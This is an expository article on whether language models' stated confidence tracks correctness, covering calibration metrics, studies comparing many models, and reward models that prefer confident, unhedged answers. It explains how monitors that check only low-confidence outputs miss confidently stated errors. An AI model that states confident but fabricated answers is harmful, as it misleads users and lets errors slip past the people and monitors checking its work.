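# Why a language model's expressed confidence can fail to track correctness, and what that means for monitoring

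## What it means for confidence to track correctness

A language model's answers usually express some degree of confidence. This may take the form of a number ("90% confident"), a phrase ("almost certainly") or a flat statement with no hedge. People use expressed confidence to decide which answers to believe, and automated checkers can do the same. Both uses depend on confident answers being right more often than hesitant ones. Researchers have tested this assumption for several years, with mixed results.

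*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of confidence failing to track correctness. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source language model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because Kalai was born in autumn. Each reply was just a date, but because the model had been told to answer only if it knew, giving a date amounted to claiming to know it.

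This case matters to a monitor, meaning any person, program or second model that checks outputs and decides which need attention. A monitor rarely has time to check everything. If it accepts confident answers and inspects only the hesitant ones, it will miss a wrong birthday stated this way, because a correct one would look the same. A monitor that saw all three replies could tell that at least two were wrong.

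### Where confidence can be read

The easiest way to get a model's confidence is to have the model state it. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to attach a level such as "90% confidence" or "high confidence" to its answers to maths problems. They believed they were the first to get calibrated statements of this kind from a model. Most later researchers skip the training and ask the model how confident it is, which works even on commercial models that expose only text. But the stated number is also generated text, so whatever shapes a model's style can shape the number too.

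Token probabilities are a second source of confidence. A token is a word or part of a word, and at each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B can be used as the model's confidence in answer B. Confidence in a full sentence is harder to get this way, because a false sentence can have high token probabilities. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally from the ones before it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, partly solved this problem by showing the model its own proposed answer, asking whether it was true or false, and measuring the probability of "True", which they called P(True).

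One can also put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in its output, and count how often it repeats itself. For an answer $\tilde{Y}$ and $M$ sampled answers $\hat{Y}_1, \dots, \hat{Y}_M$, Xiong and colleagues compute

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\},$$

which is the share of samples that match. No date came up twice in the birthday case, so each one matches only itself and scores one third, the lowest value that three samples allow. Longer answers need an extra step, because two sentences can mean the same thing in different words; semantic entropy, for instance, groups the samples by meaning before measuring their spread. Agreement picks up wavering and nothing else. A model that repeats the same wrong date ten times out of ten gets a perfect score.

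Token probabilities, agreement and probe readings are all internal confidence signals, since none of them depends on the model's stated confidence. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activations. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, agreement and probes across 30 experimental conditions and found that they were not interchangeable. Agreement had roughly twice the resolution (loosely, the power to tell right answers from wrong ones) of stated confidence, but it required about ten times as much computation.

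Even that ordering is less clear on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but stated confidence was the best measure for deciding which answers to withhold. With only 50 questions, none of these differences is reliable. On 50 competition maths problems, the researchers could extract a usable stated confidence in only three cases.

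### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 800 right. Model A states 80% confidence in every answer. Model B states 99% confidence in each right answer and 95% in each wrong one.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but Model B is badly calibrated, since none of the answers it gives at 95% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Model B's confidence ranks them perfectly, while Model A's doesn't rank them at all.

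The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width, which is a common choice. With these bins, all of Model A's answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so its ECE is 0. All of Model B's answers fall in the top bin, where average confidence is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.982 and accuracy is 0.80, so its ECE is 0.182.

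That figure depends partly on how the answers are binned. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with an equal number of answers in each. Binning Model B's answers this way puts the wrong ones in two bins of their own and raises the ECE to 0.198. In the single wide bin, slight underconfidence on the right answers had cancelled some of the overconfidence on the wrong ones. ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, report overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy. This difference is zero for Model A and 18.2 percentage points for Model B.

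The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives a probability of 50% scores 0.25. Model A scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.160. Model B scores 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.95² = 0.181, nearly all of it from the 200 errors. The score combines calibration and discrimination, and in this example Model A's better calibration outweighs Model B's better discrimination.

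AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Model B scores 1 because its right answers always carry higher confidence than its wrong ones. Model A scores 0.5 because every such pair is tied, and a tie counts as half a win, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) spells out.

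| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence when right | 80% | 99% |
| Confidence when wrong | 80% | 95% |
| ECE (ten equal-width bins) | 0 | 0.182 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.181 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Errors found in 200 checks | about 40 | 200 |

### What a monitor needs first

The last row of the table shows what happens when a monitor can check only 200 of the 1,000 answers. With Model A, the monitor can only pick answers at random, and it will miss about 160 of the 200 errors. With Model B, it checks the 200 least confident answers and catches every error. Someone choosing between the models by ECE or Brier score would have picked Model A.

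Model B's fault is also easier to repair. A developer with a batch of graded answers can learn that 95% from this model means "wrong" and 99% means "right", and relabel accordingly. Any rescaling that keeps the order leaves AUROC unchanged, and the right one can reduce ECE to zero. Relabelling can't separate Model A's right answers from its wrong ones, because every answer would still get the same number in place of 80%. A monitor deciding what to check should therefore worry about Model A's uninformative confidence before Model B's overconfidence.

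Researchers who compare signals often use AUROC for similar reasons. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) preferred it to ECE and the Brier score because neither stated confidence nor agreement between samples can safely be treated directly as a probability. Stated confidence is often on the wrong scale, and agreement over a few samples can take only a few values.

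*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues instead that a pure ranking measure is less useful for deployment, because a model can inflate all its confidences by the same amount and keep its AUROC. That seems right for a person who sees one answer at a time. A user who reads "95%" from Model B has no other answers to rank it against and is badly misled. A fixed cut-off can also work badly, since a rule to check every answer below 90% would flag all of Model A's answers and none of Model B's. So a monitor still needs calibration, or at least a cut-off set using graded answers from the same model, but neither can add discrimination to a signal that has none.

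Real models fall between Model A and Model B. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes several that lean towards Model B, with strong discrimination and high ECE. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published results on factual questions and found AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing the error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or above. The exact percentages are specific to the simulation, but they show that good calibration alone doesn't ensure that a model's confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones well.

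### Findings of 2022 to 2024

Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant through instruction tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores often come from a reward model trained on human preferences between answers. OpenAI remarked on its launch page, *GPT-4*, that a base model needs careful prompting even to respond to a question with an answer.

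We can expect pretraining and reinforcement learning to affect confidence differently, because predicting text well requires matching how often each continuation occurs. Reinforcement learning instead shifts probability towards the answers people prefer, regardless of how often they occur.

Early measurements fit this. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The larger models were well calibrated, and a few worked examples in the prompt improved calibration further. The result depended on the question format, since replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration. Models trained with reinforcement learning looked badly miscalibrated, but a single change to the temperature setting, which flattened the probabilities, largely fixed the problem on three tests. This looks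 more like Model B's problem than Model A's, in that the information was still there but the scale was distorted. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier training might do damage that no such adjustment could undo.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plotted GPT-4's probabilities for the answer letters A to D against its accuracy on part of MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects. The pre-trained model was highly calibrated, and the post-trained model was much less so. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) examined which part of post-training is responsible by comparing three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The base and instruction-tuned versions were both better calibrated than a third version that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains on preferred and rejected answers. That comparison covers one model family, but Sanz-Guerrero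 and colleagues also found base models better calibrated than their assistant versions in six more recent families.

Those results come mostly from the models' probabilities. In 2023 many commercial models didn't expose them, and researchers turned to confidence stated in words. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that assistants could often state confidence that was better calibrated than the frequencies of their sampled answers. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, they asked GPT-4 for four guesses with a probability for each and used the most likely guess. The stated probabilities were far better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.056, against 0.219 for the share of ten samples that gave the same answer. They were no better at singling out the errors, as measured by the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, which was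 0.815 for the stated probabilities and 0.820 for the sample shares.

Xiong and colleagues found a similar problem using a different approach. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, all now several generations old, and found that stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Better prompts reduced ECE considerably, but telling right answers from wrong ones remained hard. Agreement across samples helped with this more than prompting did. In their comparison, access to token probabilities raised AUROC only from 0.522 to 0.605, and neither figure is far from the 0.5 expected by chance.

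Tian and colleagues thus seem to favour confidence stated in words over agreement among repeated samples, while Xiong and colleagues seem to favour the reverse. They may conflict partly because the case for words rests mainly on calibration and the case for agreement mainly on ranking. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which compares words with token probabilities, found that which signal looks better can depend on how one measures, even when the answers are identical.

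## Eleven models tested on easy and hard questions

In a preregistered study, for which they committed to a set of analyses in advance, Michael and colleagues tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025, newer than those in the early studies. They classed five as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The six "chat" models were DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

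All eleven models were tested on six sets of questions. BoolQ has true-or-false trivia, and SciQ has science exam questions. SAT-EN tests reading comprehension with passages from an American college entrance exam, and LSAT-AR has logic puzzles from the law school admission test. For HaluEval, the researchers supplied the answers, about half of them deliberately false, and asked only how likely each was to be right. The prompt told the model that the answer was its own. The sixth set, LifeEval, was new.

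On most question sets, the prompt asked for brief reasoning, an answer and a probability between 0 and 1 that gave "an honest reflection" of the model's belief. On multiple-choice questions, the model had to give a probability for every option. The researchers rescaled these to add up to 1 where necessary and took the highest as the model's confidence. They kept only the questions to which all eleven models gave a usable response, which cut LSAT-AR from 230 questions to 86. They also dropped 54 responses in which a model said "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had no rule for scoring them.

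Overall, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. Weighting the paper's results for each model and set by the number of questions gives averages closer to 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. The gap is nine percentage points either way, so it is safer to rely on than either level. The next table averages the eleven models' results on each set.

| Question set | Questions kept | Mean confidence | Mean accuracy | Difference (points) |
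|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-EN | 173 | 82.0% | 94.4% | −12.4 |
| SciQ | 995 | 91.0% | 96.2% | −5.2 |
| LifeEval | 751 | 60.6% | 53.4% | +7.2 |
| BoolQ | 2,503 | 92.4% | 82.0% | +10.4 |
| HaluEval | 1,790 | 68.9% | 52.1% | +16.8 |
| LSAT-AR | 86 | 84.0% | 58.6% | +25.4 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest. (Accuracy on HaluEval is just the share of supplied answers that were true, so the figure there shows how readily the models believed false ones.)

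On LSAT-AR, four models got at least 95% of the puzzles right, and the other seven got between 29% and 45%. The models' stated confidence gave little sign of which group they belonged to. GPT-4o's average confidence was higher than o3's (86% versus 82%), but it got only 36% of the puzzles right, while o3 got 97%.

Confidence was also a poor guide to which set was harder. The models were more confident on BoolQ than on SAT-EN, though they got 18% of the BoolQ questions wrong and under 6% of the SAT-EN ones. The format may explain part of this, since the models gave a single number on BoolQ but had to spread their probability over four options on SAT-EN. A monitor that pooled the two sets and checked the least confident answers first would tend to start with SAT-EN, where fewer answers were wrong.

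Even so, Michael and colleagues found a strong positive relationship between confidence and accuracy. When they grouped answers by stated confidence, the more confident groups were generally right more often. The models' confidence was therefore miscalibrated but still related to correctness. However, the plots pool several models, so they are weaker evidence of how well any one model's confidence would separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

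The researchers also planned to compare stated confidence with token probabilities, which they could do for GPT-4o and the two Llama models. The comparison was less informative than they had hoped because the models reasoned in writing before answering. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the letter C is very likely to follow whether or not C is right. The token probabilities tended to be higher than the stated confidence and were often slightly worse calibrated.

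### LifeEval

Logic puzzles differ from science questions in many ways besides difficulty, which weakens comparisons between question sets. LifeEval varies the difficulty within a single task. A typical question describes an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model must guess his age at death and give its confidence that the guess is within five years of the truth. The margin can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, and the person's sex and current age also vary.

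The true probability comes from the US Social Security Administration's life tables. These give $q_i$, the chance that a person who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. For someone who has already reached age $a$, the chance that a guess of $k$ is within $r$ years is

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i, \qquad S_i = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j),$$

where $S_i$ is the chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$. If the model guesses 78 with a margin of five years, one adds up the chances of dying at each age from 73 to 83. On an ordinary test, a single answer is either right or wrong, so nobody can say whether 70% was the correct confidence for it. On LifeEval one can.

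The best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time on average. Ten of the eleven models scored between 53% and 55%, and the smallest Llama model scored 48%. The models' average confidence varied much more, from 50% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 80% for Claude Haiku 3.

With a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. Lack of knowledge does little to explain these gaps, because the margin is given in the question, and it takes no actuarial training to see that a guess at the year of a stranger's death is unlikely to be right to within one year.

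The reasoning models did much better than the chat models. Their mean ECE was 0.037, against 0.150, and the correlation between stated confidence and true probability was 0.94, against 0.48. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning training causes such differences. The pattern is also less clear on the other question sets. On SAT-EN, o3 was underconfident by 22 points. On HaluEval, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the supplied answers an average confidence of 96%, though only 52% were true.

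The models may also have memorized the life tables, which are public. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the reasoning in every LifeEval response for signs that it drew on specific values from the tables. There was strong evidence of this in over 70% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. Among responses with no such evidence, the mean ECE was 0.044 for reasoning models and 0.133 for chat models, so most of the gap between the two groups remained.

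That comparison uses fewer than 50 responses from each of the three contaminated models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a better test, because 692 of its responses showed no sign of the tables, and its ECE on those was 0.037. Memorization therefore may explain some of the reasoning models' advantage, but it can't explain all of it.

### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern they call the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence falls too little as questions get harder, so it doesn't require vanity on hard tests or modesty on easy ones.

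Suppose a model's confidence follows the rule

$$\text{confidence} = 0.45 + 0.5 \times \text{accuracy}.$$

On a task where the model is right 60% of the time, it states 75% confidence, so it is overconfident by 15 points. On a task where it is right 95% of the time, it states 92.5% and is slightly underconfident. At 90% accuracy, its stated confidence is also 90%, so it is perfectly calibrated. The same model could therefore look overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated depending on the test.

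The LifeEval averages roughly fit the rule above. Between the one-year and 20-year margins, the true probability rose by 82.4 points and stated confidence by 46.3, or about 0.56 of a point for each point of true probability. Michael and colleagues measured the effect for each model by regressing overconfidence on difficulty, which they defined as one minus the best achievable success rate. A coefficient near 0 means that confidence falls in step with that success rate, and one near 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The rule above would give 0.5. Reasoning models averaged 0.168 and chat models 0.732. Claude Haiku 3's coefficient was 0.996, so its confidence hardly changed between easy and hard questions.

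A developer could correct for the rule above by reading 75% as 60%, the same kind of relabelling that works for Model B. Relabelling wouldn't help with Claude Haiku 3 on LifeEval, which is closer to Model A. A developer would also need to know which rule applies. The results on LSAT-AR and SAT-EN suggest that the rule differs between models and between kinds of question, so a correction fitted to one workload may fail on another.

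Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to noise, arguing that confidence will vary less than accuracy if it is an imperfect signal of accuracy. Part of the pattern in ordinary tests can also be a statistical artefact. If researchers call a question hard because the models got it wrong, some questions will count as hard through bad luck alone, and confidence on those will look too high. LifeEval avoids this because life tables determine each question's difficulty before any model answers.

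*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found much the same pattern. It tested three models from 2024, Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level. When GPT-4o gave its answer and confidence together, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.9 percentage points on high-school biology, where it got 95% right, and 48.5 on expert chemistry, where it got 35% right. The models' confidence was less sensitive to difficulty than people's had been in a well-known psychology experiment. The models also stated higher confidence when asked to answer as an expert and lower confidence when asked to answer as a layman, though their accuracy was similar.

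Xu and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They showed the model ten questions and asked how many it could answer correctly, without having it answer any. For GPT-4o, this reduced the ECE on expert chemistry from 48.5 points to 16.1. They suspect that producing an answer interferes with the model's ability to judge its chances of being correct. But an estimate of "four out of ten" doesn't identify which answers would be wrong, so the method is more useful for deciding whether to give a model a batch of work than which answers to check.

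More recent results also suggest that models judge difficulty crudely. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, found that models could recognize the hardest tasks as hard, but their difficulty ratings for the other tasks barely tracked how often they succeeded. *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time. Common methods of reducing calibration error did not remove these inconsistencies.

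The hard-easy effect also complicates claims of progress. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, and Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard lists each model's accuracy and a calibration error based on its stated confidence. This error is a variant of ECE that gives more weight to large gaps. When the exam first appeared, models typically had accuracy below 10% and calibration errors above 80%. On the 2026 leaderboard, the most accurate model has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%.

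A model could achieve most of this large apparent improvement in calibration without getting any better at judging its own answers. If it states 90% confidence every time and its accuracy rises from 5% to 50%, the gap between the two falls from 85 points to 40. Accuracy doesn't fully explain calibration error, though, since the models in second and third place both get about 46% right but have calibration errors of 20% and 51%. The starting point also partly reflects how the organizers built the exam. They accepted only questions that several leading models had gotten wrong, which makes those models look overconfident.

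### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models, several of them newer than any in the eleven-model study. Their benchmark, ConfidenceBench, has 200 four-option questions in equal numbers of four kinds: spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recalling a specific word from a well-known text, and "unknowable" questions such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The first author wrote all the questions, and the researchers keep them private so that developers can't train on them. This also means that outsiders can't check them.

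Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100. The researchers explained in the prompt that 25 meant a random guess. They ranked the models by Brier score and compared them with a "calibrated-random" baseline, which guesses at random and always states 25%. The baseline's Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

The table gives the results, averaged over the three runs. The last column, which is not from the paper, shows the Brier score a model would get by stating its overall accuracy every time, as Model A does in the earlier example. For a model with accuracy $a$, this score is $a(1-a)$.

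| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
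| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
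| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasize that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. This is true but narrow, since its Brier score ties with that of Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places. Other pairs make the point better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both right about 69% of the time, but Gemini's ECE was twice as high and its Brier score was 0.213, against 0.145.

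Five models had worse Brier scores than the baseline of 0.1875, although Claude Opus 4.1 missed it by less than the variation between its runs. Missing the baseline doesn't necessarily mean a model is poorly calibrated. The baseline is the score of a random guesser that always states 25% confidence, which is penalized little because most of its answers are wrong. A perfectly calibrated model that was right half the time and always stated 50% would get a worse score of 0.25.

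The constant-confidence column gives a fairer comparison. Twelve of the 15 models beat that baseline, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of the five that did not beat the random baseline. So for most models, confidence that varied by question was more useful than a single fixed number would have been. Claude Opus 4.6 gained about twice as much from varying its confidence as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

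Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the clear failure, because its accuracy barely changed as its confidence rose. Nearly all its confidence values were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. It was also among the newest models tested, so users can't assume that a recent model states its confidence more reliably than an older one.

The strongest models made a different mistake on the unknowable questions. They usually stated 25% confidence, as the prompt had suggested for guesses, but were right considerably more often. Their low stated confidence fits the finding from the economics exam that models can recognize extremely hard tasks. Their accuracy suggests that some of the supposedly unknowable answers were guessable, though the human tester got only 28% of these questions right.

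The human tester did about as well as the best models, but was a single volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Refusals also add some noise, because several models, mainly from OpenAI, declined to quote copyrighted books, and the researchers scored each refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the questions.

Developers' own evaluations often measure something slightly different. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported how often the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or abstained on four factual tests. Those figures show whether the model declines to answer when it should, but calculating ECE or AUROC also requires knowing how confident it was in the answers it gave.

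### A favourable result on trivia questions

A smaller experiment from September 2026 had more encouraging results. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 questions from TriviaQA, a standard trivia set, and had them state a confidence with each answer. Stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, both above the 0.70 to 0.85 typical of published results on factual questions. Agreement with three further samples separated them much less well, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790, partly because the models often repeated their mistakes. All three extra samples repeated the original error on four of the nine questions DeepSeek got wrong and two of the eight Sonnet got wrong.

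The main limitation is the small number of errors. DeepSeek made only nine, so each accounts for a ninth of its AUROC. If one more of them had come with very high confidence instead of very low, its AUROC could have fallen by as much as 0.11. The questions were also easy for these models, which got more than 90% right, so the result doesn't show that the same confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones on harder questions.

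The researchers also corrected the scores by hand. They reviewed every answer that the automatic scoring had marked wrong, reversed seven of these decisions across the two models, and removed one disputed question, about the origin of French fries. For example, the answer key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model had correctly answered eight. Marking a confident right answer wrong makes a model look overconfident. But the review covered only answers marked wrong, so any wrong answers that matched a faulty key would still count as right.

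Meyer and colleagues then kept the answers fixed and changed only the wording of a follow-up question about confidence. One version asked for the probability that the answer was right, and another for the probability that it was wrong. On average the confidence scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a cut-off of 0.8. A monitor using that cut-off would have treated those answers differently depending on the wording.

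In a longer writing task, DeepSeek made five claims about each of 20 people and gave a confidence for each claim. Wikipedia supported 83 of the 100 claims, contradicted five and didn't settle the other 12. Average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones. A monitor that accepted every claim with at least 90% confidence would have accepted one of the five false claims.

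## Reward models that prefer confident answers

The tests in the previous section measured finished assistants. The effect of post-training is easier to see in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' comparison of base models and assistants, which covers six open-weight models (ones anyone can download). The figures below are for MMLU questions and use answer-letter probabilities to measure confidence.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, assistant | ECE, base | ECE, assistant |
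|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

All six assistants were more accurate than their base models but worse calibrated. On average, accuracy rose by 4.8 percentage points and ECE rose by 0.158. The researchers also ran each assistant without the chat template, the markers that separate a user's messages from the assistant's. Average ECE was still 0.131 higher than for the base models, so most of the increase comes from the training. The template added the other 0.027, which the researchers link to models being more confident in answers presented as their own.

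Gemma 3 4B, the extreme case, got 42% of the questions wrong, and its ECE and Brier score on its chosen answers were both about 0.42. Both scores would equal the error rate if a model put all its probability on its chosen letter every time, so Gemma 3 4B seems to have been almost certain of its answers whether they were right or wrong.

Stated confidence also got worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the models each of the four options in turn and asked for their confidence in it as a percentage. Average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the assistants. A model that answered 100% for every option would score 0.75, because three of every four options are wrong. The base models stated their confidence poorly, and the assistants were closer to endorsing every option.

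These comparisons show that post-training as a whole harms calibration, but not which part is responsible. One suspect is the reward model.

### The same response with two confidence scores

To train a reward model, developers typically collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for which one people chose. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the reward model $R$ learns by minimizing

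$$-\log \sigma\bigl(R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. It has no separate term for truth. If people tend to choose confident responses, the reward model can learn to reward confidence along with whatever else they like.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models prefer confident answers. They took responses from RewardBench, a standard set of chosen and rejected responses, and added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the end. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3, so the score carried no information about the response. They explained the scale to the reward model in a prompt, then made four comparisons.

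| Responses compared | What the reward models did |
|---|---|
| Chosen and rejected, with no confidence scores | Usually scored the chosen response higher |
| Chosen with low confidence, rejected with high confidence | Scored the rejected response higher much more often than before |
| The same chosen response with high and with low confidence | Favoured high confidence |
| The same rejected response with high and with low confidence | Favoured high confidence |

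The last comparison is the most informative because a reward model that rewarded calibration would favour high confidence on a good response but low confidence on a bad one. Every reward model in the study tended to favour high confidence, though to different degrees. The preference was weaker when the researchers removed the prompt explaining the scale, so part of it depends on the prompt's emphasis on confidence.

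Those reward models are now old, but newer ones have a similar bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one then at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They compared plain answers with the same answers preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A reward model that can tell correct answers from wrong ones should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. All five instead preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer dropped by 22.6% on average.

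Fein and colleagues also ran a version of the confidence-score test with the labels "low", "medium" and "high". They measured the rank correlation between the label a reward model favoured and whether it had picked the right answer. A well-calibrated reward model would have a high correlation, but the five models' correlations ranged from 0.001 to 0.350.

Subtracting the direction in a reward model's activations that distinguishes hedged from plain answers partly repaired the bias against hedging. Afterwards, all five models favoured plain answers on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions they had ranked wrongly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The same technique was less reliable for the confidence labels. At full strength, it raised the correlation from 0.182 to 0.386 in one model and lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 in another.

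More confidence doesn't always earn a higher score, though. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports earlier results in which reward models scored plain statements above emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative rewards. These results suggest that, in ordinary prose, reward models mainly penalize expressions of doubt. A model trained on such rewards would learn to stop hedging, but not necessarily to insist that it is right.

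### What a bonus for confidence does

Suppose a reward model gives each response the score

$$r = q + b\,s,$$

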